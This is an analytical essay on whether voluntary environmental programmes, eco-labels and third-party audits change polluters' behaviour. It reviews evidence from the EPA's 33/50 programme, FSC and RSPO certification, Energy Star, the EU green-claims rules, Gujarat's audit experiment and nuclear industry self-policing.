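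A voluntary agreement may not suit the people living near the factory. If there is a 30 percent chance of a law, a regulator who settles for a cut of 24 tonnes has done well by the usual accounting, because the cut is cheap. But waiting would have brought the neighbours an average cut of 30 tonnes. In effect, they lose some clean air so that the company can save money, and how much they lose depends on who bargains better.

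The formula doesn't include the share of harm the company itself bears, so a threat can work even on slow, untraceable pollution that doesn't harm the polluter, as long as legislators care about it. But the company's actions must affect whether the law passes. If the law will pass anyway, the company has reason to prepare for it but not to bargain.

### When some companies do all the work

Threatening a whole industry brings back the free-rider problem, and Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that companies can still reach an agreement despite free-riding. In their example, two identical companies each emit 10 units and earn $100, and cutting x units costs a company x² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if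 the industry misses that target. Under the tax, each company would cut 2 units at a cost of $4 and pay $32 on the other 8, leaving it with $64.

Now suppose that one company refuses to do anything. The other can still meet the target by cutting 4 units itself, which costs $16 and leaves it with $84. That is less than it would have if the two shared the work, but more than the $64 it would have otherwise, so it goes ahead. The free rider keeps its full $100. The public still gets the whole cut, but the total cost doubles from $8 to $16 because each further unit costs more to remove than the last.

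If there are twenty such companies and the target grows in proportion, the same arithmetic shows that seven companies do all the work, at nearly three times the cost of sharing it equally. Seven is the smallest group whose members do better than they would under the tax, so none of them can leave without bringing the tax on itself. The fixed target makes each of the seven indispensable, whereas the twenty companies in the earlier model of shared blame made no effort because no single company's effort decided the outcome.

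This result relies on a regulator who will impose the tax even if the industry misses the target narrowly. No company can meet the larger target alone, so an industry in which nobody acts is also stable. Dawson and Segerson expect companies to settle on the outcome that is better for all of them, which is presumably easier when a trade association organises it. They also cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized companies in agreements made through trade associations. The agency worried less about the lost pollution cuts than about the whole agreement collapsing.

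### The 33/50 programme

The EPA launched 33/50 in 1991, asking companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The agency wrote to chief executives in several waves, starting with the 600 companies that released the most. About 1,300 companies, which accounted for over 60 percent of the 1988 total, agreed to take part.

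Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that the programme required very little of companies. They did not have to set a numerical target, and they faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Participants received publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. The EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam), but participants faced fewer inspections.

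33/50 carried no explicit threat of its own, but the chemicals it covered were coming under regulation anyway. Two of them deplete the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was phasing them out by 1996. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 classed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and companies could expect binding standards from 2000. These rules gave every company that used the chemicals a reason to cut back, whether or not it joined the programme.

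By the EPA's count, the programme reached its 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. But the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that 40 percent of the reductions the EPA was counting had happened before the programme existed and that 25 percent came from companies outside it (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*).

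### Why the studies of 33/50 disagree

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether 33/50 achieved anything beyond that. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry from 1989 to 1993 and found that participation reduced releases. Vidovic and Neha Khanna's *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises* (2007) examined 19 industry groups and attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to an independent trend. Bi and Madhu Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

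Even the raw figures depend on which companies a researcher includes. The table shows how far releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995, as reported in Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper. The number of companies or plants is in brackets.

| Group compared | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% (1,287) | 30.4% (6,143) |
| Publicly traded companies in the study | 42.4% (197) | 43.6% (171) |
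| All plants of participating companies | 52.3% (1,060) | 39.5% (5,751) |
| Plants of the publicly traded participants | 46.3% (126) | 42.8% (1,908) |

Participants have a clear lead in the full records but no lead among publicly traded companies, which researchers often prefer to study because they publish financial data.

The results also depend on how a study accounts for changes over time. Releases were already falling when the programme began, perhaps because the Toxics Release Inventory had recently started to publish every plant's figures. A company that had been cutting releases since 1988 could join in 1991, carry on as before and look like a success for the programme. In *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, an early draft of their study, Bi and Khanna (2008) acknowledge that Khanna and Damon's result disappeared when Vidovic and Khanna's first analysis allowed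 for earlier cuts and for changes affecting all companies in a given year. But they point out that other researchers made similar allowances and still found an effect. Innes and Sam, for example, found reductions during the programme and in the three years after it.

Bi and Khanna criticise studies that count every plant owned by a participating company as a participant. In their draft, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033 had committed themselves. Counting them all mixes each committed plant with almost five others that may have done nothing, which dilutes any effect. In their published paper, the effect is indeed weaker in company-level data. However, the plants that committed may have been those that had already planned cuts, and statistical corrections for self-selection may not fully remove that bias.

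Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 paper also used plant-level data but reached the opposite conclusion. It compared committed plants only with other plants whose parent companies had joined. This removes the differences between companies that join and companies that don't, but it also hides any effect that a company's pledge had on all its plants.

Their result is less negative than it sounds. Participation had no statistically significant effect in two of the three main versions of their model, but it significantly reduced releases in the third, which took account of government inspections. The estimate in the first version implies that participation lowered a plant's releases by 43 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from 75 percent lower to 29 percent higher. With only 126 committed plants, the study could have missed a substantial benefit. But a larger sample of 8,583 plants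 also showed no significant effect. When Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participation appeared to increase releases, though the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. The same method can therefore give opposite answers on two versions of the same public records, so the choice of method can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies.

Another choice is whether to count the two ozone-depleting chemicals. They made up about 14 percent of the 1988 total and fell by 86 percent, while the other 15 chemicals fell by 40 percent, so roughly a quarter of the overall reduction came from substances that a treaty was banning. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left them out. According to Bi and Khanna, she found that the programme reduced releases in some industries, and to some parts of the environment, but not in others. Griffiths, Wheeler and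 Wolverton add in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) that in most industries she found no reduction relative to non-participants. She also raised the possibility that companies had lowered their reported releases by sending more waste for recycling rather than by producing less of it, which was the programme's aim.

33/50 probably did not cause most of the decline the EPA celebrated. It may well have sped up cuts at some plants, especially those that joined early. In Bi and Khanna's draft, plants that joined in 1991 made the largest reductions, and those that joined later did no better than non-participants.

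### Metal finishers under threat

The Strategic Goals Program is a better test of the regulatory-threat model, because the threat was explicit. In 1995 the EPA proposed strict new limits on wastewater from metalworking plants. In 1998, while that rule was pending, the agency and several trade associations launched a voluntary programme for metal finishers, who plate and coat metal parts. Its seven goals for 2002, measured against 1992 levels, included 50 percent cuts in water use and in metals released to air and water, and a 90 percent cut in releases of organic chemicals. Participants got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to fill in the paperwork. About 550 plants had joined by the end.

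Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence in their 2007 draft that joining the programme reduced a plant's emissions. Their measure of the regulatory threat, however, was associated with lower emissions among both participants and non-participants. The results published in 2009 were somewhat more favourable to the programme. Griffiths and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, summarise the published version as finding that participants did no better than non-participants at first but made relatively larger cuts in later years. The threat was still associated with lower emissions in both groups.

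This doesn't look much like Dawson and Segerson's industry, where free riders do nothing. A metal finisher who expected the rule to pass would have had to clean up with or without the programme, so some of the cuts may have been early compliance rather than an attempt to prevent the rule. The draft also measured air emissions, while the threatened rule concerned wastewater, so it could have missed the threat's main effect. The link between a water rule and cleaner air also needs an explanation.

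The final rule, signed in 2003, exempted metal finishers, and their national association called this "the achievement of a generation". A voluntary programme that helps to remove the threat of regulation behind it may leave the public less protected than the law would have.

### Ohio's invitation

Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the country and wanted a better image. In September 2007 its environmental agency wrote to 100 of the plants with the highest emissions, inviting them to join the Tox-Minus Initiative and set their own five-year goals for cutting emissions. Forty-four accepted, and nine others joined uninvited. All 53 reported on their first year, but only 42 reported on their second. The recruitment materials mentioned no penalty or new law, though Griffiths and colleagues suggest that companies may have expected compulsory cuts if the voluntary ones failed.

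Griffiths and colleagues, all EPA economists, matched 48 participants with 48 similar non-participants and followed their air emissions up to 2012. Invited plants cut their emissions by more pounds than uninvited ones, whether or not they joined, and participants cut more pounds than non-participants. Neither difference was statistically significant when the cuts were measured in percentages.

The averages in the paper help explain the conflict. Between 2003 and 2012, emissions fell by about 694,000 pounds per plant among participants and about 172,000 among all non-participants, before any matching. But participants had started with almost four times the emissions, so the percentage falls were similar, at 69 and 63 percent. The fall in pounds matters more to the people breathing the air, but the percentage is a fairer guide to whether a plant tried harder than its peers.

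Griffiths and colleagues think that plants may have taken the invitation as a warning that the regulator was watching, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only about 21 of the 96 matched plants had not been invited. The estimated effect of an invitation, about 708,000 pounds, is too large to take literally because it exceeds the average fall in emissions among participants. Ohio had also picked plants for their high emissions in 2005, and some of them had probably had an unusually bad year, so their emissions would have fallen anyway.

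Existing law seems to have helped the programme, which may have worked best where inspectors already had powers to act. Participants cut the chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act by more than non-participants did, both in pounds and in percentage terms, although the percentage result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Evidence from many programmes

Comparing a programme's members with non-members cannot detect the effect of a threat that influences both groups. Comparing places with and without a programme is one way around this. Bui and Kapon (2012), cited by Griffiths and colleagues, found that states' voluntary pollution-prevention programmes lowered the average plant's annual toxic releases by 10 to 15 percent compared with plants in states that had none. The comparison includes any benefit that spreads to non-members, but states that set up such programmes may differ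 in other ways.

Griffiths and colleagues' survey of national programmes is less encouraging. Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, improved energy efficiency, but participants in Climate Wise, an energy and emissions scheme, improved for only a year or two before their advantage disappeared. Ski resorts in the Sustainable Slopes Program performed no better than other resorts in the programme's first five years.

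Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled nine studies and concluded that voluntary programmes fall short of expectations, as EPOnline's *Study* (2008) reports. Their definition of environmental performance included the time a company spent out of compliance with the law. That is reasonable to count, but it differs from pollution, because a company can obey every rule and still release large amounts of an unregulated chemical. Many voluntary programmes are supposed to reduce that kind of harm. Pooling also doesn't correct the baselines and comparison groups of the original studies.

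A 2007 review of case studies of voluntary programmes, including 33/50, found no convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvement. The reviewers, writing in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, still saw a role for such programmes, but found it hard to recommend them where the public wants major changes in behaviour.

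## When do eco-labels change what producers do?

A regulatory threat works only on companies within a regulator's reach, and many governments are too weak to make one credible. Eco-labels rely on customers instead. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a leading label for wood and paper, in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a convention to stop tropical deforestation. The founders hoped the market would reward good forestry where the law did not.

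### Qualities that buyers cannot see

A buyer can see a table's colour in the shop and will learn within a few months whether it wobbles, but can't tell even after twenty years of use whether the wood came from a well-managed forest. Economists call this a credence quality, because buyers have to take it on trust. Whether eggs are free-range and whether AI made a photograph are also credence qualities. Buyers who can't tell careful producers from careless ones will pay both the same price, so the careful ones earn nothing extra to cover their higher costs.

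A credible label can solve this problem. An independent inspector checks the forest, and buyers who care about the forest can pay more for certified wood. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) adds that certification may give producers easier access to markets and credit. These rewards can persuade careless producers to improve or careful ones to maintain their standards.

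Suppose that ordinary timber sells for $100 a load and that buyers would pay $30 more if they knew the forest was well managed. Good management costs $20 a load and inspections cost $5, so a strict label earns a producer an extra $5 a load. The timber industry then launches its own label, with lax rules that cost only $4 a load to meet and do a little good. If buyers know the difference between the labels, they will pay only $6 more for timber with the lax one. That label then earns a producer an extra $2 a load, which makes it less profitable than the strict label.

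If buyers can't tell the labels apart, they pay the same premium for both, based on the average quality of labelled timber:

premium = $30 × (strict label's share) + $6 × (lax label's share)

| Strict label's share of labelled timber | Premium per load | Gain with the strict label | Gain with the lax label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30.00 | $5.00 | $26.00 |
| 80% | $25.20 | $0.20 | $21.20 |
| 50% | $18.00 | −$7.00 | $14.00 |
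| 0% | $6.00 | −$19.00 | $2.00 |

A producer always earns $21 more per load with the lax label than with the strict one. Each producer who switches to the lax label lowers the premium for everyone, and once that label covers just over a fifth of labelled timber, producers lose money on the strict one. Eventually only the lax label is left. This can happen without anyone lying, and switching is more profitable when buyers are slow to notice the fall in quality.

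Self-selection can weaken a strict label even without a rival. With the same numbers, a producer who already manages the forest well pays only for inspections and gains $25 a load, while one who has to improve gains $5.

The FSC has had a rival since 1999, when European forestry associations founded the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) as a more flexible alternative. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025), in *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, report that by 2019 the PEFC covered 320 million hectares and the FSC just over 200 million. The FSC has survived despite its stricter rules, perhaps because enough professional buyers know the difference between the labels. The two sets of rules have also grown somewhat more alike.

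### Does certification save forests?

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) tested whether FSC certification reduced deforestation in Mexico, which had the third-highest number of FSC certificates in the developing world. They matched certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compared how their rates of clearing changed over time. They tested several time lags and groups of forests and found no statistically significant effect.

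Their 2015 working paper, which reached the same conclusion, used satellite images from 2001 to 2012 of 64 forests that were certified at some point and 2,946 that never were. The main estimates implied that certification increased clearing by 18 to 33 percent, but none was statistically significant. The matched comparison is compatible with anything from roughly a quarter less clearing to four fifths more, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

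There was also very little clearing to prevent. The average forest in the sample covered 3,645 hectares and lost less than four hectares a year. The groups that brought certification to Mexico had deliberately started with forests that were already well run. Managers may have changed how they logged without changing how much forest they cleared, but inspectors' requests for changes provide little evidence of that either. *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (2014), a working paper, examined 1,162 such requests sent to 35 certified Mexican forests and found that most concerned minor procedural issues. It also describes a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, in which most requests called for substantive changes in practice, so Mexico may not be typical.

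Certification seems to have achieved more in some other places. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compares certified and uncertified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. It estimates that FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but left more holes in the remaining forest. *Inviting oversight* (Rana and Sills, 2024) finds that certification made deforestation less likely in the Brazilian Amazon, where logging makes it easier for farmers to enter a forest and clear it illegally. But Dröge and colleagues cite studies that found tiny effects in parts of Peru and Cameroon and none in Sweden.

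Dröge and colleagues compared more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between forest loss and the share of forest that either scheme had certified. This is weak evidence against certification, because the FSC covers only about 5 percent of the world's forest. If certification reduced losses by a third on 5 percent of a country's forest, the country's total loss would fall by less than 2 percent, which a comparison of national averages could easily miss. But the finding suggests that certification on its present scale won't stop deforestation. About 85 percent of certified forest is in Europe and North America, even though the founders were mainly worried about the tropics.

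### Palm oil and the forest that was left

Palm oil is a better test, because growers were clearing forest quickly. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the main certification scheme, covered around a fifth of world production in 2017. Its rules barred certified growers from new planting after November 2005 on primary forest or land of high conservation value. For years, the rules still allowed growers to clear other forest that loggers had already damaged.

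*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,331 plantations from 2001 to 2015, including 163 that were certified or had begun the process. The study matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and estimated that certification reduced the annual rate of deforestation by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 percent. It found no effect on the clearing of forested peatland and no convincing effect on fires. The deforestation result held in most versions of the analysis, but not when sparser tree cover was counted as forest.

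The fall of a third amounted to only about 21 square kilometres of forest saved by 2015. The certified plantations were old, first planted in 1993 on average, and had little forest left. By 2015 they had lost 84 percent of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38 percent at uncertified plantations. About 97 percent of the loss at certified plantations came before they started certification. In 2015, certified land held less than 1 percent of the forest that remained on Indonesian oil palm plantations.

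The scheme let companies certify their plantations gradually, so a member could begin with the land where compliance was cheapest. Of the 59 member companies in the data, 25 had no certified plantations. The prospect of certification may also have caused some deforestation before certification prevented any. Carlson and colleagues think it plausible that some growers cleared forest early, before the RSPO introduced sanctions in 2010 for planting without a conservation assessment.

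Many palm-oil companies have since gone further and pledged not to produce or buy palm oil from newly deforested land. Like eco-labels, these pledges depend on pressure from buyers. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) compared 328 plantation concessions linked to mill owners with such pledges to 164 linked to mill owners without them. Average annual deforestation fell from 7.10 percent in 2001–2012 to 0.48 percent in 2018–2020 in the first group, and from 7.12 to 0.62 percent in the second. The companies that made pledges largely kept them, but deforestation fell by about as much among the suppliers of companies that made none.

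Stigler and colleagues suggest that all growers had less reason to clear forest by then. Palm oil prices were low, the government had restricted new plantations, and only about a tenth of the land in either group still had forest in 2012. Under these conditions, a company could easily keep a promise not to clear forest.

The pledges may have reduced deforestation more than this comparison shows. By 2020 they covered about 83 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, and mills changed buyers often. A grower with no committed buyer might still have avoided clearing land for fear of losing future customers. Non-members in the chemical industry may have reacted similarly. The estimate also has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way, which is large compared with a deforestation rate of half a percent. Stigler and colleagues argue that companies should keep their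 pledges, since they could matter more if prices rise and governments relax their rules. The argument is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it in Indonesia.

### Energy Star and the gasoline-powered alarm clock

Buyers who pay for forest and palm-oil labels mostly benefit other people. Products with Energy Star, a US government label for efficiency, also lower the buyer's own electricity bills. The EPA launched the label for computers and monitors in 1992, and by 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models in over 60 product categories. Qualifying products were generally 10 to 25 percent more efficient than the federal minimum.

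The programme reported that in 2008 it saved Americans more than $19 billion in utility costs and prevented 43 million metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions. By those figures, buyers saved about $440 per ton of emissions avoided, so they had a good reason to look for the label even if they didn't care about the climate. But the savings go to whoever pays the utility bill, so a landlord has less reason to look for the label when buying a refrigerator for a tenant who pays that bill.

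A private benefit also makes a label worth faking. The congressional auditor, by then called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), tested Energy Star by inventing four manufacturers and submitting 20 fictitious products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also certified a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a heat pump supposedly more efficient than any on its list.

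Who chooses and pays the inspector matters for any label. Before GAO's investigation, Energy Star relied mostly on manufacturers' own figures, and only four of the 20 products in the investigation needed independent verification. For two of those, the programme chose the firm that did the checking, and GAO judged the safeguard effective. In another case, the investigators avoided the check by declaring that their product met a safety standard. After the investigation, Energy Star began requiring independent testing.

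This was a practical remedy because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, whereas nobody can test a plank to find out how the forest was managed. Competitors can run the same tests. Complaints from rivals had already led to a dispute over how LG tested its refrigerators, and programme officials told GAO that some companies tested each other's products. GAO did not examine how well these later checks worked. Its investigation therefore shows how easily a fictitious product could get the label, but it does not measure how many real products were falsely labelled.

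Two of the four manufacturers invented for the investigation received purchase requests from real companies because they were listed as Energy Star partners. GAO took this as a sign of how heavily American consumers rely on the brand, but that goes a little too far, because the requests came from businesses. Sales of labelled products can't show how much shoppers valued the label either, because government policy also supported demand. Federal agencies generally had to buy products that carried the label or met a similar federal standard, and states were about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for efficient appliances.

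### Europe's rules for green claims

Few labels have a government's purchasing power behind them, and many aren't seriously checked. In its *Green Claims Directive* proposal (2023), the European Commission cited a 2020 study of 150 environmental claims on a wide range of products. The study classed 53.3 percent of them as vague, misleading or unfounded, and found that 40 percent had no supporting evidence. The larger figure includes claims that were merely too vague to check, so it doesn't mean that half of the claims were false.

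The Commission also cited an assessment of 232 environmental labels, almost half of which had weak verification or none. Consumers often could not tell which labels were independently checked, and the Commission concluded that this put companies with reliable labels at a disadvantage. This is the same problem as in the timber example, but the Commission relied largely on surveys and consultations and did not measure how many companies had switched to a laxer label.

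Since 27 September 2026, an EU directive has restricted these practices, with no transition period for existing labels. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that a business may show consumers a voluntary sustainability label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and other interested parties, and accept any business willing and able to comply. A competent third party, legally separate from the scheme's owner and the business, must monitor compliance.

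The directive also bans general claims such as "eco-friendly" and "green" unless the business gives a clear explanation alongside them or can show recognised excellent environmental performance. A product can show such performance by earning the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national label such as Germany's Blue Angel, or by reaching the top level under another relevant EU law. Businesses may no longer call a product carbon neutral on the basis that they have paid to offset its emissions.

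These rules address labels that nobody checks, but they still let each scheme set its own requirements, however weak. The lax timber label would remain legal if its owner published its rules, consulted the right people and hired an independent inspector to confirm that producers followed them. Buyers might even trust it more, since they would know that every label on the shelf had passed the same legal test.

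The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, welcomed the directive and urged governments to apply it promptly. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies still have no clear way to prove their claims. The Commission's 2023 proposal would have set rules for the evidence behind specific claims, but it has not become law.

### When a label is likely to work

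A label is most likely to change what producers do if it offers buyers a private benefit, covers something outsiders can test, sets a standard above current practice, and has few competing labels. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and no study here isolates the effect of any one of them.

The best-supported condition for an eco-label to change what producers do is that its standard exceeds current practice. Mexico's certified forests were already losing few trees, and most of Indonesia's certified plantations had already lost their forest, so certification had little deforestation to prevent. Where certified growers still had forest to clear, they cleared less of it. But a stricter standard also deters the producers who would have to change most, unless the premium rises with it. A scheme can reduce this problem by requiring companies to certify all their land by a fixed date,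 so that they can't certify only the land that needs little change.

The case for testability is nearly as good, provided someone runs the tests. Energy use was just as measurable before 2010, but Energy Star certified the alarm clock without testing it. Satellites have made deforestation easy to see, but at the time of Carlson and colleagues' study, certified growers did not have to publish the boundaries of the areas they had promised to protect. Outsiders could see that trees were gone, but not whether the grower had broken a rule.

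The evidence for private benefit comes mainly from Energy Star, which also owed some of its success to rebates and compulsory government purchasing. Still, more people will probably pay to lower their own bills than to protect a distant forest. The evidence on rival labels is the weakest. The FSC has lasted more than 25 years alongside a larger and more lenient competitor, so a strict label can evidently survive if enough of its buyers know the difference. A retailer's purchasing department could study the rules of two labels, though most shoppers can't be expected to study those of 232.

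## What separates real compliance from compliance on paper?

An organisation can adopt a formal structure, such as a safety department or a written procedure, but keep it apart from its daily work. Sociologists call this decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how this can happen even if nobody sets out to deceive.

Outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments, experts and procedures. Having them makes it easier to borrow money and to answer charges of negligence, whether or not they improve the organisation's work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and staff who followed every rule might get little done. Managers therefore keep the official rules but let staff work things out informally. They also avoid inspecting the work closely, because a strict inspection would document the gap between the rules and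 what staff do. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals, which they said tried to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is doing their job, which Meyer and Rowan call "the logic of confidence and good faith".

Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan note that customers can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Safety is more like schooling, because a badly run plant can, by luck, go years without an accident.

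Their paper was theoretical. Later researchers looked for decoupling by comparing what companies had signed with what they did.

### Late joiners and low-effort certificates

In 1994 the US Department of Energy and the national associations of electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration was considering tradable emission permits, and the industry wanted to show that no law was necessary. Companies chose their own targets for 2000, reported their own progress every year, and could leave at any time. They faced no penalty for missing their targets.

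*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) compared 83 utilities that joined a voluntary environmental programme with 49 that did not. Sixty-two of the participants had helped design the programme and joined in March 1995, and the other 21 joined later. The early joiners cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants did, but the late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole.

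The early joiners had more reason to take the programme seriously. They had higher regulatory expenses, their states' members of Congress had greener voting records, and they were more often among the largest sellers in their states. They had also invested more in controlling air pollution, while the late joiners had invested less than even the companies that never joined. By the time the late joiners signed, staying out could damage a company's reputation. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined, a criticism that a company could avoid by signing, whether or not it cut its emissions.

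The size of the early joiners' cuts is uncertain. In the paper's worked example, an average utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour in four years. The paper calls this a relative decrease of 14.1 percent, but it is a drop of 70 percent, which few owners of coal plants could have managed. The study could also have missed a moderate reduction among the late joiners, because there were only 21 of them. But Bi and Khanna's draft found the same pattern among early and late joiners of the 33/50 programme.

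Certificates can hide similar differences. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a company to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and audit its own progress, but it sets no limits on pollution. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes a study by Aravind and Christmann (2011), which found that certified companies that had spent little time or money on maintaining their management systems performed no better environmentally than companies without the certificate. A buyer can therefore learn little about a supplier's pollution from the certificate alone. The companies that implemented the standard thoroughly may also have been better run from the start, in which case the standard explains only part of their performance.

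Some certified companies may comply only on paper because they lack the skill to do more. Christmann and Taylor found that certified firms in China complied to different degrees, depending on their own capabilities as well as on pressure from customers. Companies that lack the skill probably need technical help more than stricter inspection.

Pressure from government also affects whether companies keep their promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied US industrial facilities that had committed themselves to self-regulation. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. The second result is in tension with the bargaining models, in which companies agree to cut pollution because they are threatened. Perhaps threats lead companies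 to make commitments, including some that only want the threat to go away, and surveillance then makes them follow through.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This suggests that self-regulation is unlikely to reform an industry's worst members, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace traditional enforcement.

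### Who pays the auditor?

Many schemes rely on third-party audits to find companies that comply only on paper. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who will want its business again next year. A large experiment in India tested the effects of changing this arrangement.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired their own auditors, as companies do in most voluntary schemes. As safeguards, the state required audit teams to have qualifications in science and engineering and limited each team to 15 plants a year. It also barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

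The system still worked badly. Auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

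Working with the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
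- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions in both groups. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit, and particulates are the fine particles in smoke from a plant's boiler.

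| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not eliminate them. Auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found.

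Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. So the improvement did not come only from volunteering by firms that were already more honest.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest gap compared with the differences between plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly either, because the cuts came from plants that had been far above those limits.

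Only the dirtiest plants responded, probably because slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take bribes if nobody repeats the readings, and an auditor who faces re-checks still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. There is some separate evidence for accuracy pay: auditors under the new system reported markedly higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers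 might have started colluding with the auditors.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Their result may also help explain why outside certification did so little for Responsible Care, though even completely independent certifiers might have missed high emissions there.

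### How nuclear operators police each other

The American nuclear industry found another way to make inspections effective. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies running the country's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its system works in four steps.

The process begins with the institute sending a team to inspect each plant every couple of years, including experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people at work. Because the visiting staff do the same jobs at their own plants, they can tell whether workers follow the written procedures.

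The institute then rates the plant and shows the ratings to the members' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others, who know that the plant's failings could cost them money.

A poor rating can also affect a plant's insurance. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which takes the institute's evaluations into account.

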